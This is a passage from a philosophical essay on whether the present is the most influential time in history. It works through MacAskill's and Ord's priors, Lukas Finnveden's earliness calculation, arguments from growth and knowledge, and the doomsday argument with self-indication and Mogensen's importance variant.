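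The choice of period causes a similar problem at the start of the record. Counting by centuries gives a 50 per cent chance of the event in the first century, while counting by years gives 99 per cent. After 2,000 centuries without the event, the two methods give almost the same answer. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, suggest modifying the rule for events spread over time.

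MacAskill's last objection is that, on Ord's prior, the event should already have happened. The chance of no event in 2,000 centuries is 1 in 2,001 under Laplace's rule and about 1 in 80 under the Jeffreys prior. Either we have been lucky or the prior set the initial chance per century far too high.

Wiblin is willing to believe that the most important century is in the past, and suggests it may have been when the first self-replicating molecules appeared. But Ord's argument depends on an event that closed off the future, and this one did not, since humanity can still go extinct or lock in its values. Extinction raises a further difficulty because only survivors can look back over the record, and they will always find that their species has survived, however great the danger was. It is disputed whether they can treat their survival as evidence that the danger is low.

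### An event in a period and a property of a person

If only three people will ever live, Laplace's rule gives a 1/2 chance that the event happens in the first person's lifetime. The chance that it doesn't happen then but happens in the second person's lifetime is 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/6. For the third person, the chance is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. MacAskill objected that these add up to 3/4, whereas the chances of being the most influential person should add up to 1.

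| | The event happens in this person's lifetime | This person is the strongest of the three |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Second person | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Third person | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| Nobody | 1/4 | 0 |

The missing quarter is the chance that the event never happens. Including that chance is reasonable for a lock-in or an asteroid strike, but not for strength, because one of the three must be the strongest (leaving ties aside). A strong person early in history also doesn't prevent a stronger one from coming later.

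Ord is therefore estimating how likely a certain event is in a certain period, whereas MacAskill is estimating how likely a certain person is to rank near the top of everyone who will ever live. MacAskill draws this distinction in the interview, where he describes Ord as judging the probability of some arbitrary event that has never happened before.

Getting from Ord's probability to MacAskill's takes several more steps. People alive at the time must be able to affect the event and know enough to do so. MacAskill gives the example of a rural farmer in the Central African Republic, who could not use today's opportunities to protect the long-run future even if this were the most influential time. If the million most influential people in history are all alive now, a randomly chosen person among eight billion has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of being one of them. Combined with a 1 in 20 chance that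 the event happens in our time, this gives about 1 in 160,000, which is still far higher than MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

The event must also be followed by a vast future, which extinction rules out. Will Kiely, a commenter on the 2019 essay, argued that the most influential remaining century must come before civilisation ends, so the chance that it is ours must be at least as high as the chance of extinction this century. MacAskill admitted that he was not fully comfortable with how his priors handled extinction. He replied that if the world ends soon, we may easily be the most influential of the people who remain, but that the worlds that matter for deciding what to do are those in which humanity survives and a very large future follows. Ord's argument therefore directly supports the hinge of history claim when the event is a lock-in of values, but supports it much less when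 the event is extinction.

### Averaging the priors

We can use several priors at once. Davidson gives each one an initial weight, then shifts weight towards those that made the observed record more likely. MacAskill agrees that we should give some weight to models that favour early people, and thinks little depends on whether we count those models as part of the prior.

Averaging over priors helps Ord's argument less than the initial weights suggest. If we put 99 per cent of the weight on a prior that spreads the event evenly over ten billion centuries and 1 per cent on Laplace's rule, which gives a chance of about 1 in 2,000, the average is about 1 in 200,000. That is far above the 1 in ten billion that the even spread gives on its own. However, 2,000 centuries without the event were almost certain under the even spread and had only a 1 in 2,001 chance under Laplace's rule. Once we adjust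 the weights for this, the average falls to about 1 in 400 million.

A less extreme rule fits our quiet record much better. If the chance of the event in the first century was 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 2, the chance of a record as quiet as ours was about 1 in 3. With the same 1 per cent starting weight, the average is about 1 in 900,000, or 11,000 times higher than under the even spread. A person can therefore be nearly sure that MacAskill's prior is right and still reach a far higher probability than it gives, provided the alternative gives more weight to early centuries without putting almost all of it on the very first ones.

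How much weight each prior deserves depends on whether being the most influential is more like being the first or being the most extreme. Firsts, such as the first nuclear war or the first permanent lock-in, tend to come early if the hazard is roughly steady, so a rule like Ord's is appropriate for them. MacAskill's rule is correct for extremes, such as the strongest or funniest person who will ever live, if the trait varies at random. Each of *n* people then has a 1/*n* chance of being the strongest.

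On the lock-in view, who is most influential depends on when the first lock-in happens, because nobody born after it can do much about the long run. Before the lock-in, influence may well rise as knowledge improves. MacAskill thinks that altruists at almost any time in the past would have done better to pass their resources on than to spend them. Someone in the 1950s might have concentrated on nuclear war, which, by the figures he attributes to Ord, is about a hundred times less likely than AI to cause an existential catastrophe. He concedes that people could already have worried about AI and engineered pathogens then, and that opposing fascism and Stalinism may have been a better use of resources than passing them on. If influence grows until a lock-in and then collapses, the most influential people live shortly before the lock-in, and their place in history is no more random than its date.

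## The view that being early is the surprising part

If humanity has a vast future, people alive today are extraordinarily early in history, even if this century turns out not to matter much. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris made this point in a 2020 reply to MacAskill. About a tenth of everyone born so far is alive now. Being in the most influential group the size of today's population, out of everyone who will ever live, is therefore only about ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people. A critic who demands incredible evidence that we are influential should demand almost as much evidence that we are early, which few people doubt.

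We can observe our birth rank, but not how many people will follow us. But the hinge of history claim includes a vast future, and in such a future a birth rank near 100 billion is early. Shlegeris took this as a reason to suspect that the future is short or that we live in a simulation. Anyone who rejects both possibilities has already accepted nearly all the improbability that MacAskill finds in the hinge of history claim.

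### How much improbability is left

A commenter named Lukas, probably the researcher Lukas Finnveden, turned the point into a calculation. He imagined a history of 10^100 people and picked one of them at random. The chance that this person is among the 10^10 most influential is 10^-90, and the chance that they are among the 10^11 earliest is 10^-89. By Bayes' theorem:

P(influential | early) = P(early | influential) × 10^-90 / 10^-89 = P(early | influential) / 10

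The two tiny numbers cancel almost completely. This leaves an ordinary question about history, which is how likely the most influential people are to be among the first 100 billion.

| Chance that one of the most influential people is early | Chance that an early person is one of the most influential |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
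| 10^-89 (influence has nothing to do with earliness) | 10^-90 |

Only the last row gives a prior as low as MacAskill's. To hold a prior near his, a person would have to be almost certain that influence is not concentrated at the start of history. Lukas would assign 30 per cent probability to influence being unrelated to date, 40 per cent to its falling over time at various rates, and 30 per cent to everything else. If any pattern that favours early people gets a decent share of the probability, the resulting prior is far above 10^-90.

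The calculation also answers another commenter, Greg Lewis, who couldn't see how MacAskill's possible priors could span ten orders of magnitude, from one in a million trillion to one in 100 million, while his final estimate runs only from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The range narrows because a larger future lowers the chance of being influential and the chance of being early by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. Lewis also thought that readers of MacAskill's chapter could easily miss how much the estimate depends on our being early. Ben Snodin, in *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, thought it a shame that the chapter did not really give numbers for the prior and the final estimate.

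Shlegeris had described MacAskill as believing that early times are no more likely to be influential than later ones, but MacAskill denied this. He gives all times equal chances only before knowing when he lives, and he updates dramatically on learning that it is the early twenty-first century. He thanked Lukas for clarifying the debate and called our earliness an enormous update, though not as large as Ord's falling prior would make it. His own range of 0.1 to 1 per cent corresponds in the table to a 1 to 10 per cent chance that the most influential people are early. The match is rough because he also counted our living on a single planet and our fast growth as evidence.

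He added that, for believers in the hinge of history, being early is much stronger evidence than the familiar arguments about when advanced AI will arrive. In his future of a trillion trillion people, the prior probability of being among the ten billion most influential is 1 in 100 trillion. If half of those ten billion are early, earliness alone raises this to 1 in 20, a Bayes factor of about five trillion. Raising it further to 1 in 10 takes a factor of only about two, which is less than he grants to a single medical trial. Reaching 1 in 10 from 0.1 per cent takes a factor of about 110.

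Lukas's calculation used a group of ten billion, roughly everyone alive at one time. With MacAskill's group of one million, a random early person's chance in the top row falls from 5 per cent to 1 in 200,000. But if the million most influential people all belong to one generation, the chance that the generation is ours is still about 5 per cent.

Using the factor of ten also means treating the first 100 billion people alike, although we know we are the most recent of them. We should assign our generation more than a tenth of the probability given to early people if influence rose throughout the past, and less if it peaked when the founders of the great religions were alive.

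### No vast future makes us ordinary

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky argues that assuming slower progress does not make our position in history less special. He thinks AI could bring the technology for settling the galaxy within this century, though he was sceptical for years because living at such a moment seemed absurd. A more cautious reader might expect the same technology in 500 years, or even in 100,000 years, after many civilisations have risen and fallen. On a chart of the galaxy's whole history, that reader's date and Karnofsky's would be less than a pixel apart. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he likewise says that a wait of 100,000 years would still leave us among the earliest intelligent life in the galaxy.

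The alternative is that neither people nor their machines will ever spread through the galaxy. Distant settlements may be impossible to build or maintain, nobody may want them, humanity may destroy itself first, or another species may prevent them. Karnofsky gives these and similar possibilities a combined probability of more than 50 per cent. He objects only to treating them as near certain, because that would require "wild" confidence about the limits of technology or the choices of distant generations.

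Karnofsky uses "wild" in two senses. The cautious reader's view is wild because it puts us in an improbable position, while the sceptic's view is merely overconfident. A person can be overconfident about rockets without believing anything strange about their own place in history. His title therefore claims slightly too much, but his argument does establish Shlegeris's premise that nobody can combine a vast future with an ordinary place in it. We can also observe part of what makes our position unusual. People in a typical period of a settled galaxy would see inhabited planets all around them, but we find no sign of anyone else.

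People can live early in the galaxy's history without being alive at the decisive time. At 130 million births a year, another 100,000 years would bring 13 trillion more people, about 1,600 times the eight billion alive today. All 13 trillion would count as early on Karnofsky's chart, and any of them could make the decisive choices. He accepts that the slower timetable is less urgent for our generation.

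### Does coming first give people more influence?

People can affect only those who come after them, so early people can affect more people than later ones can. MacAskill points out that this advantage is small if all that matters is the number of people still to come. The first person who ever lived had only twice as many people ahead of them as the person in the exact middle of history will have. Early people have a much larger advantage only if their choices last and later people cannot undo them.

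MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* quotes a passage from C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* that describes how this could happen. Lewis writes that each generation has power over its successors, but also limits the power of its predecessors by changing what it inherits and rebelling against tradition. If one generation learned to shape its descendants however it liked, through eugenics and scientific education, everyone born afterwards would be weaker. They might have marvellous machines, but that generation would already have decided how they would use them. Lewis imagined "one dominant age" that escapes the control of all earlier ages and controls all later ones, with only a few hundred people holding the power even within that age.

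This is a form of lock-in, so influence peaks when the lock-in happens instead of declining from the beginning. Lewis set his dominant age, only as an illustration, in the hundredth century AD. That would be very early in a history of a billion years, but about a trillion people would be born before then, so it would count as late in Lukas's calculation.

One commenter on MacAskill's essay argued that the direction of causation mostly favours our ancestors rather than us. Assuming a big future, and knowing only the size of each generation, he would give about a 20 per cent chance that the most influential moment was in the past and a 1 per cent chance that it falls in the next ten centuries. Taking causation into account raised the first figure above 50 per cent but the second only to 2 per cent.

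Shlegeris offered more specific reasons to expect early times to be risky:

- When there were very few humans, a volcanic eruption could have wiped them out.
- Once people have settled distant parts of space, many settlements will never be able to reach one another again, so no single disaster can destroy them all.
- Technology may first give people the means to destroy the world and later the means to make extinction almost impossible.

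He thinks we should judge these reasons as if we did not know which period we lived in, and that they look quite plausible when we do. Only the last reason points to a period like the present. The first humans faced great danger but had little influence by MacAskill's measure. Lukas accepted that the earliest people are also more likely than most to be among the least influential.

MacAskill argued that being early should raise our estimate of our own influence only so far. If being early were enough, hunter-gatherers and medieval farmers should have been able to do more good than we can. He thought a bag of oats would do more good sold at today's prices to fund an altruist now than in the hands of an altruist in their time. A reader replied that a 50-kilogram bag sells for only about £6 today but was worth far more, relative to other people's wealth, in the Middle Ages. A medieval altruist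 also had less competition, and might have been the first to write down the arguments for animal welfare or have helped to establish science.

Their disagreement depends partly on what counts as the same unit of resources. In his 2019 essay, MacAskill suggests a megajoule of stored, usable energy, which might be grain in the past, oil today and antimatter in the future. By that measure, each unit gave a medieval altruist a larger share of the world's wealth than it gives us, so the comparison makes the past look better than one that holds the share fixed. MacAskill still favours the present because he thinks knowledge matters more than wealth.

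### One planet and fast growth

Even if we assume nothing about AI, the present differs from most of a vast future because we live on one planet and our economy is growing at a rate that cannot last.

MacAskill gives three reasons why people on a single planet might be unusually influential. The first is Parfit's point that a single disaster could kill everyone. The second is that a given amount of resources is a larger share of the total than it would be in an interstellar civilisation. If people settled 100 million star systems, each with an economy the size of ours, a fortune that is a millionth of the total today would be a hundred-trillionth. The third is that anyone can now communicate with almost anyone else instantly, whereas a message to the nearest star would take four years and one across the galaxy would take 100,000. MacAskill thinks that these facts together, especially the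 small size of our civilisation, should make us consider the hinge of history claim much more likely.

He then limits the update in two ways, the first of which concerns risk. The annual chance of a catastrophic asteroid collision is about one in 100 million, and astronomers have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres wide. Many mammals survived the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and humans are far more numerous and better equipped than those mammals were. Most existential risk researchers worry more about AI than about asteroids. Ord puts the total risk this century at about one in six, with almost two-thirds of it from misaligned superintelligence, and a second planet would offer little protection against that. The danger from AI might fall for other reasons, but leaving Earth is unlikely to end it.

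His other limit is that the period in which one group can easily influence everyone else might last thousands or tens of thousands of years. Interstellar settlement may be very hard, and even a civilisation spread across the solar system would remain close-knit, since light crosses the full width of the asteroid belt in about an hour. If so, living on one planet would not distinguish us from a great many people yet to be born.

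Limits on economic growth narrow the period further. The world economy grows at about 3.5 per cent a year. MacAskill uses the economist Robin Hanson's argument that even a much lower rate cannot continue for long on a historical scale. If the economy grew at 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, it would become about 10^86 times its present size, or 10^19 times today's entire world output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth must therefore end within a few thousand years, while the future could last for a billion years.

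MacAskill calls this the strongest argument for the hinge of history claim. He suggests that if the future depends on how people handle certain technologies, a period of fast progress is more likely than others to contain the invention of one of them. The blogger Scott Alexander makes a related point in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. He says asteroid strikes are spread evenly over time, great playwrights over people, and some other events over technological and economic advances. At 3.5 per cent a year, an economy grows nearly sixteenfold in 80 years, so more than nine-tenths of all growth to date would have happened within one long lifetime. Someone who expects the pivotal event to follow technological progress should be much less surprised to be alive for it than someone who thinks it equally likely in any year.

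Even a modest version of the argument has a large effect. MacAskill says that if there is a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, we should be at least 10 per cent confident that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. Dividing that 10 per cent equally among a hundred centuries gives ours a 0.1 per cent chance, which is also the bottom of his range.

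He objects that the argument does not favour this century over others in the next few thousand years. This is true only if fast growth continues through most of them, which he doubts. He describes the past 250 years of rapid progress as an anomaly that could well slow down, cites evidence that growth is already slowing in the richest economies, and notes that falling birth rates could make it negative by the end of the century. He uses this to argue that people will stay on Earth for a long time, which would make our living on a single planet less distinctive. But a slowdown would also make our growth rate more distinctive. If fast growth lasts only 500 years in all, the same 10 per cent is shared among five centuries, and ours receives 2 per cent.

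MacAskill's other objection is that rapid change may reduce the influence of altruists who care about the distant future. In a stable world, they could start projects that produce benefits over centuries, which most other people would neglect. When technology changes quickly, such plans soon go out of date. This weakens the case for slow institution-building more than the case for influencing the technologies themselves, because he expects those technologies to determine the future if the growth argument is right.

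### The argument from rising knowledge

MacAskill also argues, without relying on a low prior, that people in the future should be more influential than we are. The influence of comparable people has risen over time, mainly because they have gained knowledge and opportunities, and both should keep growing.

His main comparison is with a well-educated European in 1600. That person didn't know that asteroids or supervolcanoes could end civilisation, and couldn't have done anything about them. They probably believed that witches summoned storms, that Belgium had werewolves and that mice arose spontaneously in piles of straw. Above all, we would have found their moral views appalling, including those on slavery, torture and the standing of women and of people of other races and religions. For these reasons, he thinks they should have passed their resources on to us.

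The contrast with 1920 or 1970 is less stark, but MacAskill thinks it supports the same conclusion. Scientists worked out the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and philosophers began serious work on population ethics only after Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* appeared in 1984. We still have no good theory of how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous value, and we know little about how well civilisation would recover from a major disaster. MacAskill hopes our descendants will look back on us as we look back on medieval people, amazed that we got so much wrong.

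Moral knowledge is the most disputed part of the comparison. As MacAskill says in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, someone who thinks values are just what a person happens to care about has no reason to call later values better. A Victorian with that view should have promoted Victorian values while they could, or left money to a foundation to do so. The argument from moral knowledge is more persuasive to those who, like MacAskill, think people can make discoveries in ethics.

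More knowledge also brings more competition. Carl Shulman argued in the comments on the essay that the people who eradicated smallpox got extraordinary value for their money compared with today's more crowded field of global health. Founding a field such as AI safety or population ethics likewise does far more good per person than expanding an existing field by 1 per cent. If everyone had good values and knew how to act on them, one more altruist would add very little. Shulman thought even an altruist in 1600 could have helped science and the Enlightenment grow, which might have affected pivotal events centuries later.

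The chapter's answer on smallpox is that people in the 1970s could not have known that global health would succeed so well, given how often aid had failed. This is fair for any single project, but it doesn't settle the general question, because knowledge lets a well-informed person do more, while its spread reduces what each extra person adds. MacAskill's examples clearly show the first effect but don't measure the second.

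Another objection, from Mogensen, is that the argument requires us to be more influential than everyone before us, which is itself a claim to an unusual position. By the self-sampling rule MacAskill relies on, we should start out doubting that claim, but the doubt is mild. Of the 100 billion people ever born, 7.7 billion are alive now, so the chance of belonging to the most influential group of that size so far is about 1 in 13. Ordinary historical evidence can overcome those odds.

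Mogensen's stronger objection is that MacAskill says little about earlier periods. All of MacAskill's comparisons are between the present and an earlier date (1600, 1920 or 1970), so they don't show that people in 1600 were more influential than people in 1200, or that medieval farmers were more influential than hunter-gatherers. A jump in the most recent period is as compatible with an isolated peak as with a steady rise, and MacAskill can extend the trend into the future only if the rise was steady.

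Mogensen is also surprised by the idea that influence could rise at all, given that past people affected everything that came after them. He thinks the explanation is that MacAskill's definition counts direct spending but not investment. Past people achieved much of what they did by changing the goals and abilities of those who came later, which one could classify as investment. In Shulman's example, a donor in 1600 pays for a scientific society. The donor may have been more influential than most people today if the gift counts as direct spending, but their influence was close to zero if it counts as investment. The direction of the historical trend can therefore depend on how we classify such gifts.

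Mogensen shows that MacAskill cannot define an investment as anything that aims at a distant benefit instead of an immediate one. Everything that MacAskill's altruists do for the long-run future aims at a distant benefit, so all of it would count as investment, and nobody would have any influence over the long-run future by MacAskill's definition of influence.

Even with a clear definition, the trend might not be enough to determine whether it's better to spend now or wait. Mogensen imagines a case in which the good people can do by investing has risen exactly as fast as the good they can do by spending. Someone who looked only at spending would conclude that it's better to wait, even though spending and investing were equally good at every date.

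### Where the peak could be

The case for early influence and the case for rising influence can both be partly right. A commenter on Shlegeris's post suggested multiplying the advantage of acting before others, which has been falling since the Big Bang, by the power of conscious agents to change the world, which was zero then and has grown enormously since. The product rises, peaks and then falls. The model doesn't give a date for the peak, but under it, a rising trend up to now is no evidence that the peak is far away.

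Suppose we are 90 per cent confident that influence will peak within the next 3,000 years, roughly the period MacAskill favours. If we spread that probability evenly over everyone alive now and everyone born in that period, the chance that the peak belongs to people alive now is a little under 2 per cent. If we shorten the period to 300 years, the chance rises to about 15 per cent. The size of the distant future no longer affects the answer, and most of the disagreement is now about whether influence will peak within centuries or within millennia.

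Shlegeris gave a reason for expecting a shorter period. He agreed that influence is probably rising, and that the year when someone builds the first superintelligence will matter more than 2020 did. But if influence is rising because the risk of extinction is rising, the rise can't last long in a civilisation that survives. If the risk stayed at Ord's estimate of one in six per century, humanity would have a 16 per cent chance of lasting another ten centuries and a 1 in 83 million chance of lasting another hundred. A vast future therefore requires the risk to fall, as the time of perils view predicts, and people living after that will have much less to gain by reducing it further. MacAskill could reply that they might find other ways to affect as much value, or that today's risk is lower than Ord believes. Someone who accepts Ord's estimate and sees no reason for the risk to fall should doubt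 that the future will be vast.

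## The view that the future is short

If humanity dies out within a few centuries, we are not early in its history, and there will not be trillions of later people with less influence than us. Our position, which seemed so improbable, is then quite ordinary. Dangers such as nuclear war and engineered diseases are one reason to expect a short future. The doomsday argument gives a different kind of reason, based only on how many people have been born so far.

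### The doomsday argument

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised the argument in the early 1980s but did not publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie published it in 1989. Ćirković explains it in *Is Many Likelier than Few?* with two urns that look the same, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. You draw number 7 from the left urn. You were 100,000 times more likely to draw that number from the urn with ten balls, so you should be 99.999 per cent sure that the left urn is the one with ten. Carter and Leslie use the same reasoning to treat our birth rank as evidence about the total number of people who will ever live.

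*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum 2000) and *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* both compare a history of 200 billion people with one of 200 trillion. Suppose these are the only possibilities and they start out equally likely. On the self-sampling assumption, you are equally likely to have any birth rank from first to last. Your chance of having a particular rank, such as 100 billionth, is therefore 1 in 200 billion if the total is small and 1 in 200 trillion if it is large. That rank is 1,000 times as likely if the total is small, so learning that you have it raises the probability of the small total from 50 to 99.9 per cent. Someone who had studied the dangers and gave the small total a probability of only 5 per cent should raise it to 98 per cent.

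Even with the small total, another 100 billion people would be born, which would take nearly 800 years at the present rate. Reducing the danger can also still help, because, as *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* explains, anything that lowers the starting probability of an early end lowers the final one too. With these totals, cutting the starting probability from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent would lower the final probability from 98 per cent to 50 per cent.

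The primer also lists some ways to avoid the doomsday argument's conclusion. Nobody knows how to apply self-sampling if infinitely many people will live, and our descendants may soon differ from us so much that they fall outside our reference class. If there are many alien civilisations and we count their members too, we should expect to belong to a long-lived one, which exactly offsets the doomsday argument. Olum finds this result strange because it makes our prospects depend on aliens in regions of the universe that can never affect us.

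### How self-indication cancels the argument

Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for a history in proportion to the number of people in it, and you count this evidence before considering your birth rank.

| Evidence taken into account | Odds of 200 billion people against 200 trillion |
|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 |
| You exist | 1 to 1,000 |
| You exist, and your birth rank is near 100 billion | 1 to 1 |

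The result does not depend on the numbers in the example. If *N* is the total number of people in a history, self-indication multiplies that history's probability by *N*, and taking birth rank into account multiplies it by 1/*N*. These factors cancel, so everyone should return to the probability they gave to extinction before hearing the argument. Ćirković, who rejects self-indication, accepts that the cancellation is exact.

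Whether we should accept self-indication is harder to settle. Olum imagines an experimenter who tosses a coin to decide whether to put ten people or a thousand into numbered rooms. If she draws them by lot from a very large pool, being picked is evidence for the larger number, just as an invitation was evidence for the larger party. You should then be 99 per cent sure that there are a thousand people, and finding that your room is one of the first ten brings you back to even odds. If she instead guarantees you a place however the coin lands, being there isn't evidence for either number, and finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms should make you 99 per cent sure that there are only ten people.

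The doomsday argument works if being born is like having the guaranteed place. Olum thinks being born is more like being picked in the random draw, because the experimenter can guarantee places to at most ten people. If she fills a thousand rooms, nearly everyone in them got in without a guarantee, and nothing suggests any of us had a special right to be born. His opponents can answer that there was no pool of unborn people to draw from either.

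People who reject self-indication have to accept some odd predictions. In one of Olum's cases, a nearby star has a 90 per cent chance of exploding, which would damage the Earth without killing everyone. Humanity firmly resolves to settle space if the star explodes, and not otherwise. If settlement would multiply the total number of people by 1,000, doomsday reasoning lowers the chance of an explosion to less than 1 per cent, even if the star has already exploded and its light has yet to arrive.

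*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* retells a similar case of Bostrom's. Adam and Eve know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. They want meat for dinner, so they resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. If no deer came, Adam would be extraordinarily early in a history of billions of people. By doomsday reasoning that is very unlikely, so he can be almost certain that the deer will come.

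Ćirković argues that such predictions involve no contradiction, because no event in these cases prevents its own cause, unlike in stories where time travellers kill their ancestors. But the objection is that Adam has no good reason to expect a deer, and a theory of probability can give people unreasonable expectations without contradicting itself.

### The presumptuous philosopher

Self-indication has an implausible consequence of its own, which Bostrom illustrated with a story. Physicists have narrowed the possible theories of everything down to two, one on which the universe contains a trillion trillion observers and one on which it contains a trillion trillion trillion. The evidence so far favours neither, and the physicists are about to run a cheap experiment that will decide which is true. A philosopher tells them not to bother because, by self-indication, the theory with more observers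 is already a trillion times more likely.

Most people think the philosopher is being absurd. In the doomsday argument, our birth rank cancels the advantage that self-indication gives to a large population. But the philosopher doesn't know her rank among all the observers in the universe, so nothing comparable cancels that advantage in her case.

Olum accepts that she is right if the two theories are equally credible before anyone counts observers. He adds that we might reasonably consider a theory less likely the larger the universe it proposes. Otherwise, a crank could claim that every planet has an enormous number of invisible copies and cite all the extra observers as evidence. Treating larger universes as less likely would give the physicists a reason to run their experiment, but if we also treated histories with more people as less likely, the doomsday argument would work again.

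Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a rule that avoids the philosopher's conclusion. They treat a person's evidence as the combination of two facts, that someone with exactly her memories exists and that she is the one selected from everyone in the reference class. A larger population makes the first fact more likely and the second less likely. In their example, a woman who knows only that she was born in Wales, and not in the United States, gets evidence about the Welsh share of the two populations but no direct evidence about their total. Applied to the first 100 billion people, their formula favours histories in which those people make up a large share of everyone who ever lives. That share is a half if the total is 200 billion and 1 in 2,000 if it is 200 trillion, so the odds again shift by 1,000 to 1 towards a short future.

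### A doomsday argument from importance

MacAskill accepts self-indication, so he does not think that our birth rank is a reason to expect extinction. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, argues that our apparent importance might still be a reason to expect it. He measures a person's importance by how much the most consequential action open to them could change the value of history, for better or worse. He weights the size of each possible change by its probability given that person's evidence. Like MacAskill's influentialness, this measure depends on what people could do, whether or not they do it.

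Mogensen supposes that ten billion people live during the time of perils, and that they are more important than anyone else in history. If humanity dies out during this period, 100 billion people will have lived in total. If it survives, the total will be 100 trillion. A randomly chosen person has a 1 in 10 chance of being one of these ten billion in the short history and 1 in 10,000 in the long one. Discovering that you are one of them therefore favours the short history by 1,000 to 1. As in the older argument, someone who began 95 per cent confident that humanity would survive should end up 98 per cent confident that it will not.

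He thinks the older argument fails because we already know something that makes our birth rank redundant. Everyone knows "I am here now", and exactly one person is in that place at that time whether humanity survives or not. By self-sampling, you were 1,000 times more likely to find yourself in that exact spot in the short history than in the long one, which cancels the shift that self-indication produces towards the long history. Your exact birth rank then adds no further evidence for doom, because if your spot is occupied even in the short history, you must come before everyone who exists only in the long one. Similarly, if you know that a witness reported a blue jumper, you learn nothing more from hearing that they reported either a blue jumper or a green elephant.

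Treating "I am here now" as evidence of how many people there are is open to doubt, because people can say it wherever they are. The doomsday argument still fails if the remark is not evidence, because the cancellation then comes from the birth rank, as in Olum's version.

Mogensen concludes that your importance is further evidence for a short history, because knowing where you are in history does not tell you that you are important. Self-indication cannot cancel this evidence, because we have already used self-indication, and using it again would count the same consideration twice.

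### Does self-indication cancel the argument from importance?

Whether being important is evidence of a short future depends on where in history the important people are. On Mogensen's account, we already know that we are among the first 100 billion people. In his example, all ten billion important people belong to that group whether or not humanity survives. An early person therefore has a 1 in 10 chance of being important in either case, so learning that you are important favours neither. This calculation, which Mogensen does not make, weakens his argument. He is right that being early doesn't entail being important, but evidence can be worthless even when it doesn't follow from what we already know.

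The argument needs a different assumption, that a person's importance has nothing to do with when they live.

| | Early person's chance of being important, if 100 billion people ever live | The same chance, if 100 trillion people ever live |
|---|---|---|
| Importance is unrelated to date | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| All the important people are early | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

Self-indication contributes a factor of *N*, and the factor of 1/*N* from being early cancels it. If importance is unrelated to date, being important contributes another factor of 1/*N*, so the 1,000 to 1 shift towards a short future remains. If the important people are all early, being important adds no further factor, so there is no shift.

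We are not sure which assumption is right, and even a little doubt greatly weakens the argument. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the important people are all early and a 90 per cent chance that importance is unrelated to date. An early person's chance of being important in the long history is then about 1 in 100. Your importance favours the short history by only 10 to 1, which would raise a 5 per cent probability of extinction to about 34 per cent instead of 98 per cent.

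People who believe in the time of perils or an early lock-in already think that influence is concentrated near the beginning of a long history, so they can accept self-indication and ignore this argument. The argument is a bigger problem for someone who thinks that influence could equally well fall at any time, yet still believes that we have a great deal of it. Mogensen partly anticipates this point by leaving open that our importance would add no further evidence once we had a fuller description of where we are, such as on Earth during the time of perils. Anyone who believes in the time of perils already has such a description.

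Mogensen looks for a change in our beliefs that would make our position less unusual, without concluding that the end is near. One possibility is that the risk of extinction never falls. But at 15 per cent per century, the chance of humanity dying out within 3,000 years would be more than 99 per cent, so this hardly differs from predicting that the end is near. Another possibility is that the risk falls for a very long time and then rises again when the stars stop shining, about 10^14 years from now. If enough people were alive then, the risk we face might be close to the average for all of history. We would still be unusually important, though, because our survival makes possible far more lives than theirs would.

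He thinks the argument would lose its force if we had almost no power over the long-run future. We might live during the most dangerous period in history and still be unable to do anything about the danger. He is unsure whether to accept this or the doomsday conclusion, but he leans towards doubting our influence. MacAskill also doubts our influence, mainly because he distrusts the reasoning that makes us seem influential.

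### The prior when the future may be short

MacAskill's prior of one in a million trillion applies to someone who knows that a trillion trillion people are still to come, which nobody does. Dividing a million by the average number of future people, over all the possibilities, would be a mistake. MacAskill did something similar with centuries in his 2019 essay and later corrected it.

In his 2022 reply, Mogensen shows why this is a mistake on the self-sampling assumption. Let *N* be the number of people now alive or still to come, counted in millions. If we knew that *N* was equal to *n*, the chance of being among the million most influential would be 1/*n*. Since we don't know, we have to work out this chance for each possible size and average the results, giving each size a weight equal to its probability:

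P(among the million most influential) = Σ P(*N* = *n*) × 1/*n* = E(1/*N*)

The expected value of 1/*N*, written E(1/*N*), can be far higher than 1/E(*N*), because E(1/*N*) depends mostly on the small possible values of *N*, while E(*N*) depends mostly on the large ones. Mogensen credits Kiely with making similar points in the online debate.

He gives the example of a 10 per cent chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last. *N* is then 7,700, and each of us has a 1 in 7,700 chance of being among the million most influential. Multiplying this by 10 per cent gives 1 in 77,000, and other possible futures can only add to it. The result is at least 13 trillion times MacAskill's figure. If the other 90 per cent goes to a future of a trillion trillion people, dividing 1 by the expected value of *N* would give about 1 in 900,000 trillion, a figure barely affected by the possibility of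 extinction.

Comparing ourselves with the 100 billion people born so far would give a prior of at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen thinks this gives little support to MacAskill's case, because a donor's choice depends on how we compare with later people, and MacAskill himself ranks us above everyone before us.

Self-indication, which MacAskill accepts, gives each possible future extra weight in proportion to its population. When we average 1/*N* with those weights, the *N* in the weight cancels the *N* in the fraction, and the answer is exactly 1 divided by the expected value of *N*. The formula that Mogensen calls mistaken is therefore correct for someone who accepts self-indication and has no idea when they live. But we know when we live, and once we account for that, the weights go back to 10 and 90 per cent, and our chance of being among the million most influential people is again at least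 1 in 77,000. Mogensen's paper does not discuss this complication.

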